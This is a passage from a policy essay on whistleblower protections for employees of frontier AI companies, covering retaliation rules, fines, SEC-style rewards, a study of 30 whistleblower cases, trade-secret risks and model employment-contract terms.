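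Gitau and colleagues also propose that the law presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California's already does for some reports. The law would forbid companies to use a worker's immigration status against her. It would let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, and managers who retaliated deliberately could go to prison.

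A maximum fine of 1% of revenue would be $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A fine of $10,000 would not deter such a company, but Congress should list what makes a case serious enough for a large fine. The proposal for prison sentences seems less useful, because prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what a manager intended and would probably bring very few cases.

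### Rewards, and what 30 famous cases can teach

The 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied also give some idea of what encourages people to report and what deters them. Beri and Baker took the cases from lists kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia, then used news reports, interviews and academic work to fill in 58 facts about each one. This usually took 90–180 minutes per case. When they could not establish a fact, they recorded it as unclear and gave the result as a range.

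At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money played a part in 27% of cases. Between 43% and 83% had feared retaliation, 47–77% had felt social pressure, and 40–83% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%, and four people received death threats.

All 30 people in the study spoke out, so it cannot show how many others kept quiet or what would have changed their minds. If fear of retaliation silences people, the most frightened are missing from the sample, and the figures understate how much that fear matters. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting what colleagues who stayed silent had done, but the information was too incomplete to publish. The sample is also small. Even if the lists were representative, a finding that 17 of 30 people suffered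 retaliation would be consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

Only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure for money does not show that rewards fail to attract reports. Beri and Baker's better evidence comes from the SEC's record and from a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report. They recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty, perhaps more than the SEC's 10–30%, because AI staff may be giving up very well-paid careers. The reward should stay below the penalty, or an employee and her company could break the law together and split the profit.

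Paying whistleblowers a share of penalties helps only if the penalties are large. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a 10–30% share of it would be $100,000–300,000, no more than a year's salary for the researcher in the example. The SEC's programme pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, a threshold that a single SB 53 fine could not meet. There is also no penalty to share when a whistleblower reports a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law.

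Grassley's bill offers no rewards, which seems right for a first law. A reward based on penalties helps only people who report violations, but protection also helps those who report dangers. Rewards would make more sense once Congress has set serious fines for breaking federal AI rules. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to pay safety testers, since Beri and Baker think auditors and others who already have strong reasons to find wrongdoing may need a smaller incentive.

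### Leaks, false alarms and cost

Companies have good reason to worry that a broader law would expose their secrets. Grassley's bill limits the risk by protecting only a "lawful act" of disclosure to officials or to people inside the company. It would not protect an employee who broke into a colleague's files.

But those words could also weaken the bill. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers only reports of suspected violations. The researcher's company could argue that she unlawfully disclosed a trade secret by sending her results to a regulator, and that the bill therefore does not protect her. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger. In return, it could require employees to send no more than an official needs to understand the problem.

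False alarms are a more serious objection to rewards than to protection, because a reward gives people a reason to send in weak reports. Beri and Baker answer that compliance depends on how often false reports lead to penalties, not on how many arrive. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Critics say its whistleblower office is badly understaffed, with only 30–50 employees. Each would have to handle roughly 500–800 tips a year.

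An AI office could be much smaller. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had about 26,000 AI staff, according to a count made for the Pacing the Frontier petition. If one in 100 sent a report each year and each report took 40 hours to assess, six full-time reviewers could handle them. Full investigations would take more people, and rewards or wider coverage would bring more reports. The difficulty would be finding reviewers who understand the technology and would accept a government salary.

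A mistaken warning can also hurt a company that has done nothing wrong. The harm would be modest under Grassley's bill alone, since it gives no agency the power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If both bills passed, the secretary should have to check a worker's report independently before acting on it. A worker who was reasonable but wrong should keep her protection, because workers who had to be certain before reporting a risk would usually report it too late.

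### Terms a company could adopt without a law

A company could offer most of these protections tomorrow. It should put them in employment contracts, because a court may not enforce a policy that the company is free to change. The contract could include:

> You may warn any government body, in confidence, of a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if we have broken no law, as long as you send only the information it needs. If you report such a danger to us and nobody with the power to act answers within 30 days, you may say publicly what the danger is and that we have not answered, as long as you leave out anything that would help someone copy our models or defeat our safeguards. We will never ask you to promise not to criticise us. Your vested shares are yours, and if you leave, you may sell them on the same terms as current staff. If we dismiss you within a year of a report,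 we will give you our reasons in writing, and you may ask a retired judge, chosen by both of us, to decide within four months whether your report contributed to the dismissal. Until then we will keep you on the payroll and your shares will keep vesting. If the judge finds that it did, you may return to your job or take all your unvested shares. You may still go to court. We make contractors and outside evaluators the same promises about reporting, and we will not end their access because of what they find.

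The payroll clause would also give an employee on a visa more time to find another sponsor. The clause would not cost much. If five people a year asked for a review and each earned $557,000, the median that Ganz and Koch cite for engineers at Anthropic, paying them all for four months would cost about $930,000, plus the judges' fees.

Someone who expects to lose her job could abuse the clause by filing a weak report to gain four months' pay. The company could let the judge end the payments early if the report was plainly baseless, or if she made it only after learning that the company was about to dismiss her.
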